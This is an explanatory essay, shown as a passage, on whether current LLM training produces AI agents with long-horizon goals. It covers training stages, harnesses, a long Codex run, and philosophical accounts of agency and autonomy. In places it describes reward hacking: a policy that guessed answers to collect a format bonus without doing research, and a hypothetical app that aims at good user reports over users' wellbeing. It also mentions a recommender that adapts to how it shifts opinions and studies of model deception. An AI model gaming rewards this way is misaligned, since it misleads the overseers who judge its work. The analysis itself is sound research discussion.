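# Agency and autonomy in AI systems, and whether training will produce agents with long-horizon goals

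## The question, and how current AI systems are trained

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions and adjusting them to the results. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers connect the model to tools, so that some of its text works as commands to search the web, edit files or run programs. People call these systems both "agentic" and "autonomous", often without separating the two. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, for instance, defines AI agents as systems that act "with a degree of autonomy" to achieve specific goals. But a system has agency, roughly, if it selects its actions for the sake of a goal, while its autonomy depends on how much anyone else is in charge as it does so. According to many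 arguments about AI risk, training will produce systems with both, and with goals that extend far into the future. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what training rewards.

### A coding agent left to work

In early 2026, Derrick Choi of OpenAI gave Codex, the company's coding agent, full access to an empty code repository and asked it to build a design tool. Choi reports in *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (2026) that the agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Choi did not think the tool was fit for production, but it worked. People could draw on a canvas, edit together live, restore old versions and export their designs. Codex had turned Choi's written specification into a list of milestones. It ran tests after each one and fixed any failures before continuing.

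Long runs are still rare. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which draws on usage data from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, reports a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Runs can be longer inside the companies that build the agents. OpenAI's *harness engineering* mentions single Codex runs that regularly last more than six hours, often while the staff are asleep.

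Two questions arise about the 25-hour run. Does Codex pursue a goal? And is anyone directing it?

On the first question, the repairs alone can't show whether Codex was working toward a finished design tool or following a good checklist. Codex changed what it did according to whether the code met the specification, which looks like evidence that it was working toward the tool, but Choi had also instructed it to stop and fix the problem whenever a check failed. Ordinary verbs such as "plans" don't settle the question either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, say that an agent "plans" when its output would count as planning if a human had produced it. They make no claim about what happens inside the agent.

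The second question also has a mixed answer. Nobody approved Codex's individual steps, but Choi had set the target, the constraints and the working routine in advance and could have intervened at any time.

The answers matter because the dangers differ. A system that selects actions for a distant goal may pursue it in ways its makers never considered and would not have allowed. One that runs for hours without supervision may do damage before anyone notices, whether or not it has a goal in any interesting sense. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries back, as finding that agent failures carry distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene.

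### Policy, reward and return

The terms for describing how training shapes such a system come from reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when a high numerical reward follows it. A *policy* is the system's mapping from what it observes to what it does. For an LLM, the *observation* is all the text in its input, including the instruction, its own earlier output and any tool results. The *action* is the next token or, on a coarser view, the next complete message or command. Having a policy doesn't imply that a system has goals, since even a thermostat has a policy.

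A *reward* is a number that scores behaviour, and an *episode* is one run of a task, from its start to the point where no further reward counts. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an unusually detailed account of how a team at Amazon trained an open model, includes an example of both. In a simulated music-streaming service, the model receives a request to create a playlist of an artist's most popular tracks. It calls tools that read and change the service's database. When it has finished, a program inspects the database and returns a reward of 1 if the playlist is right and 0 if it isn't.

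RL adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, which is the total reward from a given moment on. In the textbook version, later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 at the start. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.00003, so it would have almost no effect on training. With γ = 1, a reward counts the same however late it arrives.

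Current LLM training often uses that last setting. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has no discount factor in its RL formula. A checking program gives each episode one final score, which applies to every token the model wrote. A reward therefore counts in full however late in the episode it comes, but nothing that happens after the episode counts.

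### The stages of training

**Pretraining** comes first and uses most of the computing power. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next. Each prediction is scored on that single token, and there is no reward in the RL sense. The model can't influence anything, because the text continues in the same way whatever it predicts.

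The K2 team then continued training with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion additional, carefully chosen tokens. During this "mid-training", the team gradually increased the amount of text the model can take in at once to 512,000 tokens. The data included recorded sessions of agents at work, so the model had been imitating tool use for some time before it received any reward for it.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** also trains by imitation, now on demonstrations of the behaviour the developers want. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss as −Σ log p(y | x), where x is a prompt and y the demonstrated answer. The more probable the model makes the demonstration, the smaller the loss. The loss is still computed token by token, and whether an answer succeeded matters only indirectly, through the choice of demonstrations. For example, the Allen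 Institute for AI ran tests on candidate programs before using them as examples to train Olmo 3, its fully open model family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

Much of this material now consists of agents' work. Chang and colleagues used about nine million examples, and recordings of agents using tools or writing software made up about a third of the tokens the model learned to reproduce. In *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), the report on a much smaller model, that share rises from 5.7% in the first phase of SFT to 68.9% in the last. A model can therefore learn the habits of long, orderly work by copying, so good performance on long tasks is not by itself evidence of what RL has done.

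**Preference training** uses comparisons between answers instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. RL then trains the LLM to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes this procedure as the most common way to align a model with preferences. An episode is typically a single reply. In the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air, which used 75,815 prompts, an existing reward model scored each reply, with a deduction for excessive length, and the score did not depend on what a user might do next.

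*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO) as replacing the separate reward model and the RL loop with one supervised loss. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, again with one complete answer as the unit. People don't always choose which answer is better. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as the better one and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer as the worse one, and no person compared the two. Training Olmo 3 to imitate the larger model's answers had made it worse, but training on the contrast between the two models' answers improved it.

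**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. The Rufus-Air team assembled about 121,000 problems in mathematics, science and logic, and another 29,000 in programming. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. On programming problems, it received 1 only if its program passed every test the team ran.

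The model made 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, and training compared each attempt's score with the group average. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the team removed problems that were too easy or too hard.

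An RLVR episode still contains only one reply, but the reply can be very long. In the programming stage, the team raised the length limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, most of which is for the model's written reasoning. An early line of reasoning may come tens of thousands of tokens before the only reward, even though nothing outside the model changes in between.

**Multi-step RL with tools** removes that last restriction. The model acts, the environment responds, and the model must take the response into account in its next action. In the coding stage of Rufus-Air, each action is a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system), and an episode runs to tens or hundreds of commands. The reward is 1 if all of the task's tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps. An episode stops when the model gives a final answer without calling another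 tool, reaches its limit on steps or text, or when something fails.

Rewards in this stage can be less reliable. For web research, where the Rufus-Air model could make up to 100 tool calls, a second LLM graded the final answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The team at first added a small bonus for putting the answer in the required format, but removed it after the policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without doing any research. RL reinforces whatever behavior earns reward, so developers have to make sure the reward reflects how well the model did the task.

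It is hard to say how much long-task skill comes from this stage. The Rufus-Air model solved 65.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues, before its coding-agent stage and 67.8% after it. Chang and colleagues caution that they stopped this run when the computing budget ran out, so the small gain is little evidence of what a longer run would do. The result does show that a model can have most of the relevant competence before this stage, from imitation and earlier rounds of RL.

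Developers don't agree on the order of the stages:

| Model | Sequence after pretraining and any mid-training |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | SFT, RLHF, RL on reasoning, RL on agent tasks |
| Rufus-Air | SFT, RLVR, RL on instruction-following, three stages of RL with tools, RLHF |
| K2-Horizon (largest model) | RL in five separate domains, merging of the results, SFT |

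The K2-Horizon training sequence is the newest and most unusual. The team used RL to train five copies of the model, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction-following, then combined their parameters into one model. A final round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) filled the remaining gaps. These stages took 13.3 days, of which RL took 4.7 and SFT 8.6. In a model like this, SFT can change behaviour after RL has shaped it, and a tendency from one of the five copies may not survive the merger and SFT intact. Companies with closed models publish much less about their training, so it is unclear how far these proportions hold for the strongest systems. But Reid and colleagues credit RLVR and similar techniques with much of the recent improvement in agents' ability to make multi-step plans and use tools.

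### The model and the software around it

Training produces a file of parameters, also called weights. On their own the weights turn text into more text. They can't run a command, and they keep no record of one conversation when the next begins. The *harness* supplies the rest. It is an ordinary program that sends the model the instruction and a description of the available tools, reads the reply, carries out any command it finds there, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model stops asking for tools or a limit cuts it off. (Some writers, Reid and colleagues among them, keep "harness" for the loop and call the added tools and memory a "scaffold". One word for both is simpler.)

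The harness also determines how often a person must approve what the model does, from before every command to never. *Autonomous coding agents* (2025), an article by technologists at the consultancy Thoughtworks, distinguishes tools that a developer steers step by step from those that the developer assigns a whole task, and notes that some of the second kind can also run on the developer's own machine. The same model weights can be used in both kinds of tool.

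Much of the steadiness of Choi's 25-hour run came from four text files that Choi set up for Codex to reread as it worked: the specification, the plan with its milestones, a set of working instructions, and a running log of progress and decisions. Choi calls this "durable project memory" the most important technique of the experiment and credits it with preventing drift. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) likewise reports that work on the harness and written guidance raised Claude's performance well above its baseline.

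Developers now train models inside harnesses, so the model and the harness are not fully separable. A model trained on one harness format can perform worse on another, and the final round of SFT in *K2-Horizon* was partly meant to address unfamiliar formats. Still, some skill is in the weights and carries over to a new harness. After its web-research stage, the Rufus-Air model scored between 3.0 and 5.4 points higher on three search benchmarks, using a search engine that was not part of its training.

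In the Codex run, training gave the model the ability to break a specification into milestones, write the code and interpret a failed test. The harness provided the loop, the tools and access to stored files. The aim of building a design tool came from a text file that Choi had written, and with a different file the same model would have started building something else. Reading the file can't show whether the model's weights also encode aims that would stay the same whatever the file said.

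## What agency means

Computer scientists have called programs "agents" since the 1970s without agreeing on what the word means. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition even now. In their definitions, OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a person's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Some of this disagreement is about labels, but the more careful accounts differ in substance about what must be true of a system before it makes sense to say that it acts for the sake of a goal.

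### Perceiving, acting and having a goal

The least demanding account of agency comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). It defines an agent as any system that can be regarded as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and changing that environment through effectors, the parts that act on it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) puts this definition first in a table of seven influential ones. It covers nearly everything, including a thermostat, which senses the temperature and switches a heater, and a pocket calculator, which senses key presses and lights up digits. That breadth may suit a textbook that needs one vocabulary for many kinds of program, but the definition doesn't mention goals, so it can't distinguish acting for a purpose from merely responding.

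Later definitions add purpose. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in the same table, define an autonomous agent as one that acts over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". This definition depends on what counts as an agenda. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, a 2025 paper on how agents, people and environments interact, repeats an older complaint that many definitions of agency rely on undefined words such as "goal" and "action".

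According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal when it is useful to say that it does. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* adopts a version of this view in which ascribing the goal must help people predict, understand or control what the system does, and no further facts about its internal workings are needed. Dennett calls this way of looking at a system the *intentional stance*. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by tracing its calculations one by one, but it is much quicker to assume that the program is trying to capture the queen. Saying that a pocket calculator "wants to get the sum right" has no such benefit, because it adds nothing to saying that the calculator does sums.

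Dung explains the difference by how the two machines behave across situations. A system with a goal moves toward certain states from many different starting points and returns to them after a disturbance. Even bacteria do this, since they reliably avoid harmful substances. Dung also thinks the best way to predict a large language model that has only been pretrained is to treat it as aiming at accurate text prediction. These patterns exist in the behaviour whether or not anyone looks for them, so Dung doesn't think the account makes goals a matter of opinion.

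Still, describing an object as having a goal can give correct predictions by accident. For example, a rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. People who describe it as "trying to stop the water" will predict the water level correctly, but the rock isn't trying to do anything.

### Responding to what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the rock to motivate a causal definition. It proposes that agents are systems whose policy would change "if their actions influenced the world in a different way". The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does, because it would set different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

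Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of finding it are therefore:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
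- going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

If the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. The numbers also swap if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. An experimenter can vary the two probabilities and watch whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes, to find out whether the mouse is an agent without assuming that it is.

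A further experiment separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. Suppose the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm and prove that it correctly identifies a system's decisions and objectives. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and can learn of every change the experimenter makes.

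The method can reveal mistakes in safety analysis. Some researchers had proposed scoring a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues show that whether this works depends on how the designers built the user model. If they fitted it to past click data, as is common, then the way recommended content shifts people's opinions affects the model's predictions, which in turn affect the recommender's policy. The recommender would then adapt to how it influences people, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

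On this account, a thermostat alone is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would work this way, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with its design process* is an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by RL. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, but the trained policy generally won't adapt.

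This verdict may not carry over to language models. Kenton and colleagues regard humans as an easy case partly because we can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. We can also tell a coding agent. If we warn it in its instructions that the usual command for saving work now deletes it, a competent agent should avoid the command, even though its weights haven't changed. Strictly speaking, its policy hasn't changed either, because the warning is just another input to it. But the agent's behaviour has adapted to a change in what the action does, which is what the definition was meant to capture.

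### Learning what leads to what

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) looks at how a system came to behave as it does. It starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour controlled by thought. Dretske sets three conditions. An internal state of the system must correlate with a feature of its environment, the system must learn to produce a certain output in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Something in its visual system responds to red pellets, and because eating them is rewarding, that response comes to trigger pecking.

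Butlin objects that an image classifier meets them as well. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Training connected some pattern of activity inside it to the output "panda" because that pattern correlates with pictures of pandas. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Its output for one image doesn't affect which image comes next, so it couldn't learn that one output can set up a better opportunity later.

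Butlin's "instrumental view" adds what is missing. An entity is an agent if and only if:

1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning; and
2. this process is sensitive to *instrumental value*. That is, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

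Butlin argues that reinforcement learning satisfies both conditions. Pretraining does not, because the model's predictions have no effect on the text that comes next. A program that plans with a world model supplied by its programmer is not an agent either, however well it plans, because it has learned nothing.

The emphasis on history has some odd results. Suppose developers record an RL-trained agent's behaviour and train a second system by supervised learning to copy it exactly. The two behave alike, but for Butlin only the first is an agent, because only its training depended on what its outputs led to. Butlin also accepts that a perfect replica of a living adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Butlin defends this approach by pointing out that a definition based on reasoning in the moment would not easily distinguish AlexNet from an RL system that plays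 Atari games. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, but the causes of their responses are very different.

The copying case is no longer just a thought experiment, since developers now fine-tune models on many recordings of agents at work. Such a model fails Butlin's test, but that gives little reassurance about what it will do. Its history may still help predict its behavior in situations unlike those in the recordings.

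### Habitual and goal-directed control

A system can learn what pays without representing the outcomes it is after. Psychologists call this *habitual control*. The system stores a value for each action in each situation and chooses the action with the highest one. In *goal-directed control*, it keeps two kinds of information apart, how likely each action is to lead to each outcome and how good each outcome is, and combines them when it has to choose:

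value of an action = Σ (probability of outcome, given the action) × (value of outcome)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. Pressing brings food with probability 0.9 and food is worth 1, so pressing is worth 0.9. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive to the rat, away from the lever. Under goal-directed control, the value of pressing falls at once to 0.9 × 0 = 0, because food is now worth 0. Under habitual control, the stored value is still 0.9, and the rat keeps pressing until experience at the lever corrects that value. Psychologists run this test, called *outcome devaluation*, on real animals.

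In computing, the distinction roughly matches the one between *model-free* RL, which learns which actions lead to reward, and *model-based* RL, which also learns how the environment works and uses that knowledge to look ahead. Butlin counts both as agents. Dung treats habitual control as a sign of preferences but attributes a high level of goal-directedness only to the other kind of control, because only then does behaviour respond directly to the value of outcomes. The difference matters considerably for risk. A habit learned in training may produce the wrong action in a new situation, but a system that works out what its actions lead to can find a new route to the same outcome, including one that nobody rewarded or foresaw.

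### Acting for reasons

Most philosophers who write about human action also require that an agent be able to act for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of a person who reaches for a cup because they want coffee and believe the cup contains it. In work published after the instrumental view, Butlin argued that model-based RL systems already act for reasons, because they represent facts that favour an action, given their goals, and act on those facts. Dung replies that this amounts only to goal-directed control. A person's brain also calculates how to move an arm, and nobody would say that those calculations are the person's reasons.

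On Dung's own proposal, a system is an agent if it meets two conditions. First, it has beliefs, meaning information that is separate from its motives, that it can combine with other information and with different motives, and that it revises in light of evidence. Second, it can treat its reasons *as* reasons, so that it can reflect on them and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to qualify. Dung deliberately leaves out consciousness because nobody knows how to test for it, and requiring it would make agency just as hard to investigate.

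This standard is hard to apply to current language models. A coding agent can write out a plan, criticise it and replace it, which looks like reflection on reasons, but the written reasons may not be what produces the action. Timaite and Castelle note in *Agents without Agency* that it is trivial to get a model to explain an earlier output, but unclear how the explanation relates to what produced that output.

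### Agency as a profile

Several authors have given up looking for a single line between agents and everything else, and describe systems by how they score on several dimensions. Dung uses five:

- *goal-directedness*, in the sense already described;
- *autonomy*, or how far the system functions without someone intervening;
- *efficacy*, or how far it affects the world without a person carrying out its suggestions;
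- *planning*, or how far ahead its decisions depend on one another;
- *intentionality*, or acting for reasons.

Dung thinks that goal-directedness is the basic dimension of agency, and that a system with none of it is not an agent at all. A robot that moves at random may run unattended and knock things over, but it has no goal, so it would not be an agent. Otherwise the dimensions can vary independently. One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Very often neither system does. A chess engine may plan further ahead than a chatbot but score lower on another dimension, for instance, and then there is no answer to which is more of an agent.

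Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agency along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality (the range of domains in which a system can operate). They designed this account for governance, and it doesn't require a system to have anything like human mental states. They profile the Go program AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools and a Waymo self-driving car. A single score would hide differences between these systems that regulators need to know about. For example, AlphaGo excelled at Go but could do nothing else. A self-driving car is also narrow, but it can injure or kill people.

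Richard Ngo's six criteria, which Kenton and colleagues describe as much stronger than their own, come from the debate about AI risk. They are self-awareness (understanding that one's own behaviour affects the world), planning (considering long plans), consequentialism (comparing those plans by their outcomes), scale (caring about effects that are distant in space and time), coherence (pursuing one plan as a unified whole) and flexibility (changing the plan when circumstances change). Scale is the important addition, because a system could pass all the earlier tests and care about nothing beyond the next few minutes. The arguments about AI systems that accumulate power mostly concern systems that score high on scale, since resources and influence take time to pay off.

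Autonomy is not among Ngo's six, but it is part of agency for Dung and for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and it is one of Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) lists it last of seven capacities. These accounts have the odd consequence that a coding agent gains agency when a company changes a setting in its harness so that it no longer waits for approval before each command, even though the model has the same weights and chooses its commands in the same way. Chai and Railton's first six capacities include representing the world, having goals, deciding, planning and learning, and they define autonomy as the capacity to exercise those six without external control. Autonomy therefore describes the conditions under which the system uses its other abilities, and it can be removed from the list without changing the other six.

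### Six cases

Applying the accounts to the same systems shows how far apart they are.

| System | Perceives and acts | Ascribing a goal helps | Adapts if its actions have new effects | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value | Acts for reasons | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | No, unless its designers count as part of it | No | No | Keeps one quantity steady, without planning |
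| Pocket calculator | Yes | No | No | No | No | No goals, so no agency |
| Image classifier | Yes | Hardly | No, unless its training counts as part of it | No | No | Sorts images and does nothing else |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | If someone supplies the new rules | Only if it learned to play by RL | No | Plans well in one narrow domain |
| Prompted chatbot | Yes | Yes | In part, if told | Not from pretraining; arguably after RL | Disputed | Very general, but waits for a prompt and only writes text |
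| Tool-using coding agent | Yes | Yes | Largely, if told or if it sees the results | Yes, if RL with tools shaped it | Disputed | General, plans over many steps and changes files itself |

Not all of these verdicts come from the accounts themselves. Dung discusses the calculator, the chess engine and language models. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, as does Butlin, who also discusses the classifier and pretrained language models. Chai and Railton say that people don't usually count image classifiers as agents, because the classifiers take no actions beyond predicting and categorising. The remaining entries, including the whole last row, apply the definitions to cases that the accounts don't cover.

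The disagreements that matter for AI risk concern trained networks, not whether a thermostat is a very weak agent or none at all. The sharpest is over whether a policy that has stopped learning is still an agent. Butlin says it is, because the right kind of learning produced its behaviour. On the causal view of Kenton and colleagues, it generally isn't, because it can no longer adapt. To apply Butlin's view, one would study what the training process rewarded. To apply the causal view, one would change the effects of the finished system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. Both seem worth doing, since a system can inherit a tendency from training without being able to pursue it flexibly.

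The chatbot is hard to place for a different reason. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a reply is a series of outputs, though people tend to think of it as a single one, like a classifier's label. If RL scores the reply as a whole, early tokens can increase the reward by making good later ones possible. On Butlin's criterion, that might be enough for a small amount of agency within a single reply, even if the model has no goals about what the user does afterwards.

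### Objections and replies

Any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. Even a rock lying in a field maximises a function that assigns 1 to lying there. So if having a goal means behaving as though one were maximising something, everything has goals and the word "goal" is useless.

One reply is that a goal has to be a short description of the behaviour. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) formalised this idea by defining a system as an agent if stating its objective compresses the description of what it does. "It is trying to win" is short and covers an enormous number of chess positions. The made-up utility function is as long as the list of behaviour it is supposed to explain, and it can't be used to predict behaviour in situations that aren't on the list. Kenton and colleagues find two weaknesses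 in the compression test. It can't work for a system with a single two-way choice, because there is nothing to compress, and it depends only on what the system actually does, so a lucky rock can pass. Their own test avoids both problems because even a simple policy may adapt, while the rock won't.

I think these replies answer the trivial version of the objection, but in practice many goals may still fit the same behaviour about equally well. People have a good idea of which goals chess programs and animals are likely to have, but much less idea of which goals a very large neural network might have. An ascribed goal should therefore predict behaviour in situations other than those used to infer it.

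*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that a system is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*. A frame consists of four choices, which the paper calls arbitrary: where the system ends and its environment begins, which causal variables to use in deciding whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. With a coding agent, the boundary could go around the weights, around the weights and the harness, or around both of them plus the person who wrote the instructions. Whether the system counts as an agent may depend on which boundary is chosen.

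Kenton and colleagues concede much of this about their own method. If an experimenter studying the mouse leaves the cheese out of the model, the algorithm will represent the mouse as valuing its position for its own sake. They also show that a badly chosen boundary can mislead. In a common type of RL system, an "actor" chooses actions using the output of a "critic", which is trained to predict rewards accurately. Someone who models only the critic as an agent will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its rewards, though it plainly is when the two are modelled as one agent.

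*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, a 2026 paper that ranks systems by how they process information, objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and not be an objective feature of a system. That is a reason to dislike the conclusion of Abel and colleagues, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Something can be relative to a frame and still be real. Speed is relative to a frame, for example, and high-speed collisions still cause damage. Once the frame is fixed, whether the system adapts when the effects of its actions change is a question of fact. The choice of frame needn't be arbitrary if one has a purpose. For someone worried about what a deployed product will do, the sensible boundary goes around everything that is deployed.

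**Agency is something people attribute.** Timaite and Castelle go further and deny that agency is a property of individual systems, wherever their boundaries are drawn. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they hold that being an agent means being treated as one by others, above all by being held accountable. They compare six definitions of agents from AI research of the 1990s and find that none includes praise, blame or entitlement, and only one includes obligation. On their view, talk of AI systems having "increasing agency" makes no sense and is convenient for companies that may one day want to blame the software. They suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure or expect it to return a gift. If users find these ideas absurd, the system isn't yet an agent in Timaite and Castelle's sense.

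They are surely right that accountability is a social matter, and that no measurement of a model can settle who should be held accountable for the damage it does. But how the system selects what to do next is a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on who is watching or what they think of it. A coding agent, for example, either changes its approach when a test fails or it doesn't. Dung gives a further reason to keep the two questions separate, which is that superficial features such as physical appearance strongly affect whether people ascribe mental states to a machine.

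Timaite and Castelle raise a more troublesome point about some studies of deception, in which researchers tell the model that it wants to achieve something and then observe it pursuing that goal by deceptive means. Because the researchers supplied the goal, such an experiment may show that a model can pursue an assigned goal ruthlessly, but it can't show that the model had a goal beforehand.

### A working definition

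For questions about training and risk, the most useful definition of agency is *the capacity to select actions for their contribution to a goal*. This is close to the causal definition, but it treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more reliably its choices change when its goal changes, or when the effects of its actions change and it can find this out. Agency can also vary separately in other respects, such as how far ahead the relevant outcomes lie, how many kinds of goal the system can work toward, and how well it finds a new route when the old one fails. Habitual control counts as a limited form. Agency doesn't require consciousness, reflection on reasons or a particular training history, so a model that learned by imitation can qualify.

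This definition of agency excludes autonomy because a system can choose its steps to reach a distant goal even if a person approves each one. Agency is a capacity, distinct from how much of its ability a system applies to a given goal, which researchers can measure separately. The system includes both the model and its harness, unless the question is what training put into the weights.

With this definition, one could test whether Codex was aiming at a finished design tool or just following a good checklist. Suppose that partway through the 25-hour run, the tests had stopped measuring whether the tool worked, and Codex could have discovered this from the files available to it. If it was only following the checklist, it would have kept running the tests and fixing whatever failed. If it was choosing its actions to produce a working tool, it would have repaired the tests or found another way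 to check the tool.

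## What autonomy means

Writers on AI use "autonomy" in at least four senses, and a system can be highly autonomous in one sense but not at all in another. Nobody approved the individual steps while Codex built its design tool, so most engineers would call the run autonomous. Many philosophers would not, because Codex did not choose what to build.

### Four senses of the word

In robotics, a machine is autonomous if it can operate for a long time without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) adapts this idea to software, defining an agent's autonomy as how far its developer has designed it "to operate without user involvement". Involvement ranges from direct control to light supervision, and the user is whoever made the request, which may be another AI system. A coding agent that takes orders from a second model and consults it after every step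 therefore has little autonomy, even if no human is watching either. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an autonomous agent more simply, as one that acts "without human intervention", so the same coding agent would count as autonomous.

Russell and Norvig use the word differently. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of on what it perceives. One of their examples is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step, and it will do this dozens of times because it can't learn that its innate plan is failing. A vacuum-cleaning robot that learns where dirt is likely to appear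 has more autonomy than the wasp, even if someone is always watching it.

This sense is awkward to apply to language models. Their designers wrote down very little of what the models know, but most of that knowledge came from training text rather than from anything the deployed system perceived. An agent with fixed weights can still learn during a task, for example by reading an error message. But learning how to do something is different from choosing what to do, and the robot that learns where to find dirt still has the aim its designer gave it.

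A third use of the word concerns goals. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, distinguishes functioning without intervention from pursuing goals or even setting them. Any competent agent sets goals of a kind, as Codex did when it turned Choi's specification into milestones. Popa argues that the goals an AI system sets for itself are always sub-goals like these. For example, software that monitors mental health may work out for itself which inputs are warning signs and then try to get the user to seek help. It does so to improve the user's well-being, a larger aim that its designers chose.

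That seems right for goals the designers chose. But Popa also argues that such a goal is the designers' because it originates in programming and training, and this doesn't follow. Suppose the designers reward the software whenever users report feeling better, and it comes to aim at getting good reports, whatever state the users are in. That goal would come from training, but nobody would have chosen it. We would need experiments to find out whether training produces such goals.

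Philosophers of personal autonomy set the highest standard, self-government. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore divide the usual requirements into two groups in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025). *Authenticity* conditions require that the values people act on are their own, not the product of manipulation or oppression. *Competency* conditions require certain skills and attitudes, such as being able to reflect critically on one's values and adopt aims as a result. In Harry Frankfurt's influential account, autonomy involves second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes they didn't has a second-order desire that conflicts with a first-order one.

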